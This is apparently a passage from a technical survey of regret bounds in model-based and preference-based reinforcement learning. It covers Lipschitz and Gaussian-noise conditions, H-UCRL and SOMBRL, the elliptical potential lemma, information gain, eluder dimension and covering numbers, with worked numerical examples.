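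An agent can avoid the cross terms by planning with one complete environment, in which both the rewards and the dynamics are plausible, instead of with an average model plus bonuses. The second version of the lemma then evaluates every error at a real state, and the bound is only 2b · Rₙ + 2λ · Dₙ. This plan is harder to compute because the agent has to search over all plausible environments as well as all policies.

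### H-UCRL and the exponential in the horizon

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) makes that search practical. Its algorithm, H-UCRL, gives the planner an extra "hallucinated" control for each coordinate of the state. These controls can move the predicted next state anywhere within its confidence width. An ordinary planner can choose the real and hallucinated controls together, and the robot executes only the real ones. The model has to be well calibrated only for single steps, not for whole trajectories.

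Their proof controls M by assuming that everything is Lipschitz continuous:

- the true dynamics, with constant L_g, plus sub-Gaussian noise
- every policy that the agent may choose, with constant L_π
- the reward, with constant L_r
- the learned model's mean and its width function, the latter with constant L_w

With N episodes of H steps, the regret is then of order

L_w^H · β^H · √(N · H³ · I_N)

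where I_N is the largest sum of squared widths that N episodes of data could produce.

A short calculation in one dimension explains the exponent. Suppose the imagined state is a distance e from the real one, and let w be the dynamics width at the real state. After one more step with the same noise, the distance is at most

2βw + (1 + L_π)(L_g + 2βL_w) · e

The L_g term comes from the environment carrying the existing gap forward. The 2βL_w term arises because the width can be larger at the imagined state than at the real one, and the planner may use all of that width. With L_g = 1, L_π = 0.5, L_w = 0.5 and β = 3, each step can multiply the gap by 6. A gap of 1 mm after the first step could grow to 10 km by the tenth.

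For a squared-exponential kernel, whose functions are very smooth, the regret is still sublinear at any fixed horizon, because β grows only as a power of log N. For rougher kernels, the bound may be sublinear only at short horizons. Sukhija and colleagues write the bound as √(Γᴴ · N), where Γ is the information gain. If Γ grows as N^0.2, the bound is sublinear only for horizons shorter than 5.

Much of the growth comes from the planner's freedom to choose plausible dynamics that are far steeper than the true ones. Curi and colleagues show that if the agent knew L_g in advance, the factor L_w^H · β^H would shrink to √(L_gβ). This would match GP-UCRL, an earlier algorithm that nobody can implement, and they accept the exponential factor in order to have a practical method. Sukhija and colleagues reduce the growth by planning with a single function that is close to the estimated mean and whose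 kernel norm stays below a fixed limit, so its smoothness does not get worse as data arrive. The gap then grows by a factor of L_g(1 + L_π) per step, if the planning function is no steeper than g. In the example this factor is 1.5, so a gap of 1 mm becomes about 4 cm by the tenth step.

H-UCRL does much better in experiments than its bound suggests. Curi and colleagues tested it on a pendulum swing-up task that gives reward only near the top and penalizes every action. With the largest action penalty they tried, H-UCRL was the only method that succeeded, while the greedy planner learned to do nothing. But on two robot-arm tasks with smooth quadratic rewards, greedy planning did just as well.

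### A condition on future value alone

Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, assume only what the simulation lemma needs. Let U(Φ) be the average future value under the best policy when the next state has distribution Φ. They require

|U(Φ) − U(Φ′)| ≤ K · (distance between the means of Φ and Φ′)

for all next-state distributions that can occur. K then takes the place of M. Their algorithm uses posterior sampling, with one sampled environment per episode. The expected regret of an episode is at most the expected sum, over real steps, of the reward error plus K times the dynamics error, with K taken from the sampled environment. K therefore multiplies the dynamics part of the total regret once, instead of appearing as a power of H. The bound is on Bayesian regret.

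K can be small even when the dynamics are unstable. Take a one-dimensional system with next state 2s + a plus noise and reward −s² − a². If the agent does nothing, a gap between two states doubles at every step and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in 50 steps. Over a long horizon, the best policy is about a = −1.62s, which makes the next state 0.38s plus noise, so gaps shrink. The best value function is about −4.24s² plus a constant, so between −1 and 1 its slope never exceeds 8.5, whatever the horizon. Osband and Van Roy bound K for this type of system in general by 2C times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the value function, where C limits the size of the state.

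Environments with finitely many states also satisfy the condition, even without a notion of which states are near each other. If we write each of the S states as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the mean of a next-state distribution is its list of probabilities. Future value is linear in that list, and K is at most H√S when rewards are between 0 and 1.

The weakness of the condition is that verifying a bound on K requires some knowledge of the best policy's value function, which the agent is trying to learn. K can also grow exponentially with the horizon if no policy can stabilise the system.

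### Gaussian noise

A Lipschitz value function is sufficient for Osband and Van Roy's condition but not necessary, because noise averages the value over neighbouring states. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) show in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* that normally distributed noise alone provides enough smoothing for the proof.

Suppose the future value is 1 if the next position is past a finish line and 0 otherwise. Without noise, an arbitrarily small prediction error near the line can change the value by 1. With normal noise of standard deviation ν = 0.1, the average future value is the probability of crossing the line. Its slope with respect to the predicted position is at most 0.4/ν = 4, so a prediction error of 0.01 changes the average by at most 0.04.

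The general fact concerns two normal distributions with the same standard deviation ν whose means are a distance x apart. The averages of a non-negative function F under the two differ by at most

√(average of F²) · min(x/ν, 1)

where the average of F² is the larger of the two. If each reward lies between 0 and R_max, future value is at most H · R_max, so M = H · R_max/ν. The Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and the reward have all gone.

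The table continues the earlier example, with ν = 0.1 and R_max = 1. The middle columns show how much a gap at the first step grows by the last step, and the last column shows M.

| Horizon | Growth, H-UCRL | Growth, planning with one smooth function | M with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 5.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 million | 38 | 100 |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 2,200 | 200 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10³⁸ | 430 million | 500 |

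Because M is proportional to 1/ν, low noise makes an environment look difficult, but it also makes each observation more precise. In the bound of Kakade and colleagues, these two effects cancel up to a logarithm. If costs are between 0 and 1, the dynamics are linear in d known features, and d plus the number of state coordinates is at least H, the regret is of order √(d · (d + number of state coordinates) · H³ · N), up to logarithmic factors. At H = 50, the horizon contributes a factor of about 350. The algorithm has to optimise over policies and plausible models together, which is NP-hard in general, so the paper's experiments use a version with posterior sampling instead.

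SOMBRL, the algorithm of Sukhija and colleagues, avoids this search. It plans with the estimated mean dynamics and adds λ times the dynamics width to the reward, where

λ = C · H · (1 + √(number of state coordinates)) · βₙ/ν

and C is the larger of the highest reward and the limit on the kernel. The regret is of order H³ · Γ^1.5 · √N. This is worse than the bound of Kakade and colleagues by √Γ and by a power of H, and the λ² term is the reason. With C = 1, H = 10, four state coordinates, βₙ = 3 and ν = 0.1, λ is 900 and λ² is 810,000. The regret bound for one episode then falls below 1 only once the dynamics widths along the trajectory add up to about a millionth.

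Nobody uses such a λ. Sukhija and colleagues tune λ instead, and the method then works on hardware. A radio-controlled car with a sparse reward learned to drift into a parking space in 20 real episodes. Without the bonus, the same learner succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise converged to not moving. In their experiments with Gaussian processes, H-UCRL needed about three times as much computing time as their method and performed worse. Nabail and colleagues make the same assumptions of Gaussian noise and bounded rewards for learning from preferences.

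The assumption is strong because it requires the noise to be normal, equally strong in every coordinate, and independent of the state and action. In a mechanical system, random disturbances act on velocities, and over a short time step the positions follow the velocities, so the noise does not smooth out errors in predicted positions at that step. For noise that is not normal but has tails as light as a normal distribution's, Sukhija and colleagues need the Lipschitz assumptions again. Their λ then contains the growth factor to the power H − 1, and the regret bound contains λ².

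### Discounted returns

With a discount factor γ and no fixed horizon, the Lipschitz approach leads to a stability condition. The value of a state under a policy π satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · average of V(g(s, π(s)) + noise)

Move s by a small distance x. The action moves by at most L_πx, so the state and action together move by at most (1 + L_π)x. The reward changes by at most L_r(1 + L_π)x and the next state by at most L_g(1 + L_π)x. If L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, then

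L_V ≤ L_r(1 + L_π) + γL_g(1 + L_π) · L_V

and solving for L_V gives

L_V ≤ L_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γL_g(1 + L_π))

as long as γL_g(1 + L_π) is below 1. Otherwise the argument gives no limit at all. With L_r = 1, L_π = 0.5 and γ = 0.9:

| L_g | γL_g(1 + L_π) | Limit on L_V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 4.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.945 | 27 |
| 0.74 | 0.999 | 1,500 |
| 0.75 | 1.0125 | none |

Physical systems rarely meet this condition. If a robot leaves alone two objects that are 1 cm apart, they are still 1 cm apart a moment later, so L_g is at least 1. The condition then requires L_π to be below 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and below about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. The actions of such a policy would hardly change with its observations. A cut-off after 100 steps makes the limit finite but too large to be useful. It is 46 trillion for L_g = 1 and the other values in the table.

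The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because the product L_g(1 + L_π) is calculated as if every reaction of the policy widened gaps. In the unstable system above, the best policy shrinks gaps to 38% of their size at each step, but the product gives a growth factor of 5.2.

Gaussian noise again gives a bound without any such condition. Future value is at most R_max/(1 − γ), so the weight on a one-step error is γR_max/((1 − γ)ν), which is 90 for γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ν = 0.1. The Lipschitz weight, γL_V, is smaller when L_g is small. It is 7 at L_g = 0.6 and 25 at L_g = 0.7, and it passes 90 at about L_g = 0.73.

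But a real episode has to stop, and the agent collects no data on what would have come later. Sukhija and colleagues therefore let episode n last log n/log(1/γ) steps. With γ = 0.9, that is 66 steps in episode 1,000 and 87 in episode 10,000. The discounted widths beyond the cut-off add only a logarithmic amount to the sum of squared widths.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use the same weight for caution instead of optimism. Their agent adds weighted dynamics widths to its estimate of future harm. It hands control to a conservative backup policy when the harm so far plus this pessimistic estimate would exceed a budget. They assume Gaussian noise and known Lipschitz constants, but the weight in their safety theorem contains no Lipschitz constant.

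### Contacts and success rewards

Suppose a ball is falling towards the floor at 1 m/s. After one time step, its velocity is still 1 m/s downwards if it hasn't quite reached the floor, but almost 1 m/s upwards if it has just touched it. The starting heights in these two cases can be arbitrarily close, so no Lipschitz constant L_g exists. Grasping, walking and pushing involve many such contacts.

Gaussian noise removes the Lipschitz constants from the simulation lemma, but the model class can reintroduce them. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale ℓ, a function of norm B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/ℓ, so the class contains no functions with jumps. Suppose we smooth the bounce so that the velocity changes by 2 m/s over 1 mm of height. With a length scale of 10 cm, B must be at least 200. Since B is part of βₙ, this one contact makes every confidence width at least 200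 times wₙ, even where the ball is in free flight.

The experiments of Kakade and colleagues are consistent with this. With random features that approximate a smooth kernel, their method ranked first or second among eleven on five simple control tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to land and push off, it ranked seventh, with a final reward of about −1,000, compared with 3,000 for a planner given the true dynamics. In another experiment, a simulated arm and hand had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties. The method made no progress with random features, but it succeeded within ten attempts when the features were the predictions of six physics simulators, each set up with different properties for the ball. The simulators already modeled the contacts, and the theorem allows the features to be discontinuous.

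Rewards for success have the same problem: a reward of 1 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one has no finite L_r. Curi and colleagues consider their assumption mild because most benchmark rewards are quadratic or rise smoothly near the goal, but a judge who only cares whether the drawer is open does not have such a reward. Noise in the dynamics would smooth the future value, but a reward model from a smooth kernel class still could not represent the jump, and its confidence widths would be wrong near it. The jump can be replaced with a ramp, but if the reward rises from 0 to 1 over the last centimetre, L_r is 100 per metre.

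### Lipschitz networks

A neural network with standard activation functions is Lipschitz continuous, and its constant is at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices. For example, a network with three layers of norm 2 has a constant of at most 8. A designer can enforce a smaller bound by rescaling the matrices after each update. The spread of an ensemble's predictions is then as smooth as its members, which bounds L_w.

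This makes the model smooth but does not change the environment. If the limit is below the true L_g, the network cannot fit the real dynamics, and its widths will be too narrow wherever the environment is steeper than the network can be. To meet the discounted condition in the table, a three-layer network would need a norm of about 0.9 in each layer, and it could not then represent an object that stays still. Many dynamics models predict the change in the state and add it to the current state. These models can easily represent a still object, but the general upper bound on their Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the network's constant.

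Curi and colleagues point out that the policy is the one component whose smoothness the designer can choose freely. But their regret compares the agent with the best policy in the chosen class. If parking a car well requires braking abruptly at the last moment, and every allowed policy brakes gently, the agent can have zero regret and still park badly.

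## Summing over episodes: the complexity of the model class

The regret of each episode is at most a multiplier times a width wₙ, which depends on what the agent does in that episode. If b is the largest multiplier in N episodes, then

Regret(N) ≤ b · Σₙ wₙ ≤ b · √(N · Σₙ wₙ²)

where the second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the squared widths sum to 100 over 10,000 episodes, for example, the widths themselves sum to at most 1,000, or 0.1 per episode.

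Regret of order √N requires the sum of squared widths to stay nearly constant as N grows. The sum would grow in proportion to N if every episode contained something that the past data gave no information about. A complexity measure limits how many such episodes can occur for a given class of functions.

### The elliptical potential lemma

Take a reward that is linear in d features, and let xₙ be the feature difference of the pair compared in episode n, with length at most 1. Let Vₙ = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the earlier episodes, with λ at least 1. The width wₙ is the norm of xₙ with respect to Vₙ⁻¹. The elliptical potential lemma, in the form that *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) uses, gives

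Σₙ wₙ² ≤ 2d · log(1 + N/(λd))

The proof follows the determinant of Vₙ, as in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021):

1. Adding xₙxₙᵀ to Vₙ multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + wₙ².
2. For z between 0 and 1, log(1 + z) is at least z/2. The logarithm of the determinant therefore grows by at least wₙ²/2 in each episode.
3. Summing over episodes, Σ wₙ² is at most twice the total growth of the log-determinant.
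4. The determinant is the product of d eigenvalues, which start at λ each and sum to at most λd + N at the end. A product with a fixed sum is largest when all its factors are equal, so the determinant is at most (λ + N/d)ᵈ. It started at λᵈ, and the lemma follows.

For a fixed multiplier, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to one over the square root of this determinant. A comparison with a large width reduces the volume by a large factor, and the total reduction is limited, so only a limited number of comparisons can have a large width.

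With d = 10 and λ = 1, the limits are:

| Episodes | Sum of squared widths | Sum of widths | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 69 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 1,175 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 230 | 15,200 | 0.015 |

Increasing the number of episodes a hundredfold raises the sum of squares only from 138 to 230, so the average width falls almost as fast as 1/√N.

The lemma is fairly tight. An agent that cycles through ten perpendicular directions has widths that sum to about 618 after 10,000 episodes, roughly half the lemma's limit. The logarithm also cannot be removed in general. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) constructs a sequence with a single feature in which the widths sum to √(N log N/2). For N = 10,000, the feature difference grows from 0.02 to 0.21 at the rate that keeps the width constant at 0.021. Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori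 (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, get the same rate as the determinant proof by following the eigenvalues one at a time. Their method also covers sums with other powers of Vₙ.

To bound the regret, we multiply the sum of widths by b. In the earlier logistic example, with ten features and returns that differ by at most 2, the regret of an episode is at most 4κβₙ times its width, and 4κβₙ is about 410 after 10,000 episodes. The bound on the average regret is therefore about 48, although no episode can lose more than 2. The calculation also explains the κd√N rate of Pacchiano and colleagues, since the sum of widths contributes √(dN) and βₙ contributes another √d.

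The lemma also limits how many episodes can have a width above 0.1. If we apply it only to those episodes, their number m must satisfy 0.01 · m ≤ 20 · log(1 + m/10), so m is at most about 14,600 however long the agent runs. When λ is below 1, widths can exceed 1, and the proof above no longer covers them. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) shows that this happens rarely, at most 143 times when d = 10 and λ = 0.01. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends the lemma itself to small λ.

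### Maximum information gain

A kernel model can have infinitely many features, so a bound in terms of d is useless. The determinant still works if we compute it from the matrix K of similarities among the inputs. The maximum information gain is

Γ = max ½ log det(I + K/λ)

where the maximum is over all choices of N inputs. It is the most that N noisy observations can reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. With λ = 1 and similarities of at most 1, steps 1 to 3 of the proof give Σ wₙ² ≤ 4Γ.

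In the linear example, Γ is at most 34.5 nats after 10,000 episodes. This is about 50 bits, or 5 bits for each of the ten weights.

For nonlinear kernels, d stands for the number of input coordinates, for example all state and action coordinates together. The RBF kernel is another name for the squared-exponential kernel. Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that sets the smoothness, and they approach the RBF kernel as ν grows. Up to constants, the values are:

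| Kernel | Growth of Γ |
|---|---|
| Linear, d features | d · log N |
| RBF | (log N)^(d+1) |
| Matérn | N^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors |

The RBF value goes back to *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), which gave a larger exponent for Matérn kernels than the one in the table, d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)). *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) used the decay rate of the kernel's eigenvalues to lower the exponent to the table's value, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For ν = 2.5 and two coordinates, the exponent fell from 0.55 to 0.29. For the RBF kernel, known regret bounds imply a lower bound on Γ with the wrong exponent. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) uses a different construction to get tight rates for kernels whose eigenvalues decay faster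 than exponentially.

Γ often enters a regret bound twice. The Chowdhury–Gopalan multiplier grows as √Γ and the sum of widths as √(NΓ), so regret grows as Γ√N. This is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than √N, which for a Matérn kernel means that 2ν has to exceed d. The best algorithms avoid the extra √Γ by choosing inputs independently of the labels within each batch of data. Their regret is of order √(NΓ), according to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025). For ν = 2.5:

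| Input coordinates | Γ | Γ√N | √(NΓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N^0.29 | N^0.79 | N^0.64 |
| 5 | N^0.50 | N^1.00 | N^0.75 |
| 21 | N^0.81 | N^1.31 | N^0.90 |

A robot arm with seven joints has 21 coordinates if we count an angle, a velocity and a torque for each joint. Even at the better rate, halving the average regret takes about 1,350 times as many episodes.

Even for the RBF kernel, whose Γ grows only as a power of log N, the formula can be uninformative. For a million episodes, (log N)^(d+1) is about 2,600 with two coordinates and 7 million with five. When λ = 1, each observation adds at most 0.35 to Γ, so a million observations add at most 350,000. With five coordinates, the formula is therefore no better than this trivial limit unless its constant is small.

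### Eluder dimension

The eluder dimension applies to any class of functions. An input x is a surprise at scale ε if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier inputs, with squared differences that sum to at most ε², but differ by more than ε at x. The eluder dimension D is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is a surprise given the ones before it. (The formal definition also allows one larger scale for the whole sequence.)

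Suppose a gripper has force settings from 1 to 100, and a lift succeeds at every setting at or above an unknown threshold. But the object is too slippery, so every lift fails. The robot tries setting 1 and fails, but a threshold of 2 still fits the data and predicts success at setting 2. The robot tries that and fails again, but a threshold of 3 is still possible, and so on up to 100. That makes 100 surprises in a row, so the eluder dimension is 100. If the robot had started with setting 100, a single failure would have ruled out every threshold.

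The eluder dimension counts surprises when inputs arrive in the worst possible order. An optimistic robot may well try settings in that order here, because at the start every setting could succeed and optimism gives no reason to try one before another. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with the star number, which requires each function to agree with the truth on all the other inputs, not only the earlier ones. For thresholds, the star number is 2.

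A short argument connects surprises to widths. Suppose that, for every function in the version space, the squared differences from the fit sum to at most β over the past data.

1. If the width at x is above ε, two functions in the version space differ by more than ε there. Their squared differences over the past data sum to at most 4β, since each function is within √β of the fit.
2. Sort the inputs with large widths into groups, one at a time. Put each into the first group for which it is a surprise, or into a new group if there is none.
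3. If x is no surprise for some group, the squared differences over that group sum to more than ε². This can be true of at most 4β/ε² groups, so there are never more than 4β/ε² + 1 groups.
4. A group is a sequence of surprises, so it has at most D members.

The width is therefore above ε at most (4β/ε² + 1) · D times. Osband and Van Roy prove a version for agents that update their model only at the end of an episode, in which the 1 becomes H because the agent may meet the same surprise at every step before it can learn from it. Adding up the widths from the largest to the smallest gives, with one comparison per episode and predictions between 0 and 1,

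Σₙ wₙ ≤ 1 + D + 4√(β · D · N)

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* uses an ℓ1 version of the dimension in its results for nonlinear classes, and assumes that this dimension is small for both the rewards and the transitions. The ℓ1 version sums absolute differences over the earlier inputs instead of squared ones. If two functions differ by ε/2 on each of four earlier inputs, the squared differences sum to ε², so the functions nearly agree under the usual definition, but the absolute differences sum to 2ε, which is too large for near agreement under the ℓ1 version. Fewer inputs therefore count as surprises, so the ℓ1 dimension is never larger than the usual one, and the paper describes its assumption as more general.

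### Covering numbers

The other quantity under the square root is β, the size of the version space. It grows with log 𝒩, where the covering number 𝒩 is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to a given accuracy α.

The gripper has 101 possible functions, one for each threshold and one for no success at all, so log 𝒩 is only 4.6. If the agent saw labels at randomly chosen settings, it would quickly find a threshold that is right for most settings. The 100 surprises arise because the agent chooses the settings itself. The covering number measures how much data the agent needs for a reliable fit on inputs like those it has seen, and the eluder dimension measures how often it can still encounter inputs unlike them.

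| Class | Eluder dimension | Log covering number |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 100 settings | 100 | 4.6 |
| Any function on X inputs | at most X | order X · log(1/α) |
| Linear, d weights | order d · log(1/ε) | order d · log(1/α) |
| Quadratic in p features | order p², up to logarithms | order p² · log(1/α) |
| Parity of some of d bits | at most d | 0.69d |
| One ReLU unit, d inputs | exponential in d | order d · log(1/α) |

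The known upper bound on the eluder dimension includes a squared slope ratio, which is (κ/4)² for a linear reward with a logistic link. This factor is 5.7 when returns differ by up to 2, and 30 million when they differ by up to 10. Li and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the factor is necessary. They also show that the eluder dimension can be small for classes that are far from linear, such as parity functions, which indicate whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are set. A linear model with an increasing link function would need at least 2^(d/2) − 1 features to represent them.

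Together, the two measures explain the form of most regret bounds. When β is of order log 𝒩, the sum of widths is of order √(D · log 𝒩 · N). For linear functions, both measures are about d, which gives d√N again. For kernel models, Li and colleagues report from earlier work that the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain. The covering number is harder to control there because its logarithm grows as a power of 1/α rather than as log(1/α). Pavlovic and colleagues have to balance this growth against the approximation error.

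For a class of a million preference functions with an eluder dimension of 20, the term 4√(βDN) gives an average width of 0.86 after 100,000 episodes, which is hardly informative for a probability. After ten million episodes, the average width is 0.09.

### One pair for rewards, one for dynamics

The reward model and the dynamics model are fitted to different data, so each has its own confidence set and its own sum of widths. Osband and Van Roy bound the regret of an agent that observes a reward at every step. In their bound, each sum has the form √(d_K · d_E · T), where T = NH is the total number of steps, d_E is the eluder dimension, and d_K is the Kolmogorov dimension, the rate at which log 𝒩 grows with log(1/α). The sum for the dynamics is also multiplied by K, the sensitivity of future value to the next state.

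With preferences, *Human-in-the-loop* gets

√(D_P · log 𝒩_P · H · N) + √(D_T · log 𝒩_T · N)

up to logarithmic factors, where P refers to the transitions and T to the preference function. Only the first term has a factor H, since the agent sees H transitions in every trajectory but a single label for the pair. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF* (2025) doesn't learn a model of the dynamics, but it also combines one measure of each kind. It uses a variant of the eluder dimension for errors in value functions, and a bracketing number.

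The class that is harder to learn dominates the bound. If the preference function has 10 weights, the transitions have 200 and an episode has 10 steps, the dynamics term is about 632√N and the preference term is about 10√N, so a simpler reward model would barely improve the bound. However, this paper measures regret in preference probability. A bound on lost return would multiply the preference term by something like κ, and that term would dominate once κ exceeded 63.

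### Comparing whole trajectories

For linear and kernel rewards, the function class is no more complex for comparisons, which involve 2H steps, than for single steps. The feature difference of a pair is a sum of 2H single-step features, with minus signs for the second trajectory. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a comparison adds at most 2H times what the single steps would add separately to the matrix Vₙ. The number of features stays the same, and H affects the information gain only through the number and precision of the observations.

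The dynamics and the value functions are harder to treat this way, because a method that learns values step by step needs a reward at each step. Mao, Fan and colleagues proved a √N regret bound for general function classes in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (2026). The bound accounts for both difficulties of preference feedback, the long trajectories and the comparisons. Their algorithm is Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ), and they measure complexity with the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED). An ordinary eluder dimension for rewards counts surprises at single states and actions, while DEED, as its name suggests, applies the idea to pairs of whole episodes.

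In linear MDPs, where transition probabilities and rewards are linear in d known features, DEED is of order dH. This is also the number of weights in a model with d separate weights for each step. The regret of RTPQ is then of order

dH√N · max(H^1.5, κ)

up to logarithmic factors. (The paper writes 1/κ for a problem-dependent constant κ, which is the usual notation when κ is the smallest slope of the link function.) If returns can differ by as much as H and the link is logistic, κ is always the larger of the two. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, d is 80 and the bound is about 18 million times √N.

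That is still far too large to predict anything, but the bound for the randomised algorithm in the same setting has a factor of d³ where RTPQ's has d. The randomised algorithm's √N term is more than a thousand times larger in this example, and its bound also has a constant term. Mao and colleagues call their rate near-optimal, up to factors that depend on the horizon and the problem, compared with linear MDPs in which the agent sees numerical rewards. One of those factors is κ, which is exponential in the range of returns, so "near-optimal" describes only how the rate depends on d and N.

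### What no algorithm can avoid

*Human-in-the-loop* proves a lower bound for linear classes by reducing another problem to preference learning. In that problem, the agent sees one bit after each episode, success or failure. To solve it with a preference algorithm, we run the algorithm's two policies and report the successful trajectory as the winner, or toss a coin if both bits are the same. If the success probabilities are p and p′, the first trajectory wins with probability (1 + p − p′)/2, so the algorithm receives valid preferences with a linear link. A good preference algorithm would therefore also solve the success-or-failure problem, so it can't do better than the best possible method for that problem.

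The resulting lower bound is of order (d_P + d_T)√N, where d_P and d_T are the numbers of features for the transitions and the preferences. The upper bound for the same classes is larger only by logarithmic factors and a factor of √H in the transition term. The paper conjectures that the upper bound is the loose one. Because the link in this construction is linear, the lower bound does not show whether the flat ends of the logistic curve necessarily increase regret.

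With finitely many states, seeing only the total reward of each trajectory is not a serious obstacle. In *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues study an agent that observes this total as a number. For large N, the agent's regret is of order √(SAH³N), which is nearly optimal.

For nonlinear rewards, however, learning from totals can take exponentially more episodes than learning from the reward at each step. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step environments with known dynamics and a reward that is a generalised linear function with d weights. An agent that sees the reward at each step needs on the order of d²/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in d to get within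 0.1.

A small example shows how adding rewards can hide information. Let u measure how well an action matches a hidden direction, minus a threshold. Suppose the first step gives a reward of u if u is positive and u/2 if it is negative, and the second step always gives −u/2. (We can add constants to keep the rewards positive.) Either reward alone determines u. The total is u/2 when u is positive and zero otherwise, so an agent that sees only totals learns nothing about the direction until it happens to pick an action above the threshold.

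Chen and colleagues also give a positive result that does not depend on the structure of the reward class. It uses coverability, which compares every policy with one fixed distribution over states and actions at each step. For a given choice of distribution, consider the largest ratio between how often any policy takes some action in some state and how often the distribution does. The coefficient C is the smallest value of this largest ratio over all choices of distribution. With S states and A actions, C is at most SA, because the uniform distribution gives each state-action pair probability 1/(SA). If log 𝒩 is about d and total rewards lie between 0 and 1, on the order of CdH³/ε² episodes are enough. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and C = d = 80, this is 640 million.

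For each h, the algorithm collects a trajectory that follows the new policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. This shows which steps affected the outcome. With preference feedback, it compares each of these trajectories with one from the reference policy. The guarantee is the same except for a constant that depends on the judge's precision, which the theorem omits.

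The algorithm also must choose the reward function and the value function together, by maximising the predicted value minus penalties for fitting the data badly. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first, and then being optimistic only about the value function, can fail because the fitted reward may steer the agent to places where it gathers no useful data and, in the worst case, never recovers. This matters in practice because most systems that learn from preferences fit a reward model first and treat it as correct while they train the policy.

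### Neural networks

A ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that the class of single ReLU units with d inputs and weights of norm at most R has an eluder dimension of at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). With R = 2, ε = 0.05 and d = 20, this lower bound is ten billion. Linear functions with the same number of inputs have an eluder dimension of order d · log(R/ε), which is about 74.

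The proof uses many points on a sphere, spaced so that no two are close together. For each point there is a ReLU unit that is positive in a small cap around it and zero at all the other points. If the true function is zero everywhere, the agent can visit one point after another, and each time the next cap might still contain a reward. The order of the points doesn't matter, so the star number is just as large. With preference labels, every comparison between two points outside the rewarding cap is equally likely to favor either one.

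A large eluder dimension does not prove that a problem is hard, and Li and colleagues mention cases where bounds based on it are far too pessimistic. But Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) prove in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer, finding the best action can take exponentially many trials, even if the agent observes the exact reward each time. Learning from preferences can't be easier, because an agent that sees the exact rewards of two actions can generate a Bradley–Terry label from them. An efficient preference learner would therefore also solve the problem with exact rewards.

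Optimism can make matters worse. Dong and colleagues give a case in which the true reward is linear but the agent considers all two-layer networks. An optimistic agent then needs exponentially many trials, because some network always predicts a high reward somewhere the agent has not yet tried.

They propose aiming instead for a local maximum, a policy that small changes cannot improve by much. Their algorithm follows the model's predicted return without optimism, and trains the model to predict the slope and curvature of the true return as well as its value. For two-layer networks, its regret relative to an approximate local maximum grows as N^(3/4). If the reward is also concave in the action, as it is for certain networks with negative output weights, every local maximum is global and ordinary regret grows as N^(7/8). The theorems require noiseless rewards, so they do not cover one-bit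 preference labels.

A bound based on the eluder dimension may therefore be correct for a deep reward model but give no useful guarantee, because D is larger than any possible number of episodes. The assumption that the true reward belongs to the class of neural networks is too weak to give a useful bound.

One option is to freeze all layers but the last, which makes the reward linear in the features of the frozen layers. With a 4,096-dimensional feature vector of length at most 1 and λ = 1, the elliptical potential lemma limits the average width to 0.76 after 30,000 comparisons and 0.21 after a million, before the multiplier is applied. The largest possible width is 1, and 30,000 is about the number of human labels used for InstructGPT, according to *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. The true reward also has to be linear in the frozen features. If training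 changes the features, the matrix Vₙ mixes old and new ones and the proof no longer applies.

Bounds based on coverability avoid the eluder dimension, but they still depend on the logarithm of the covering number, which for a network is roughly proportional to the number of weights. For a reward model with 8 billion weights and ε = 0.1, the bound of Chen and colleagues is about 800 billion episodes, before including the factors for coverability and the horizon. Deep reward models learn from far fewer labels, so these complexity measures do not capture what makes them work.

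## Two complete guarantees compared: UBP2 and PROSTO

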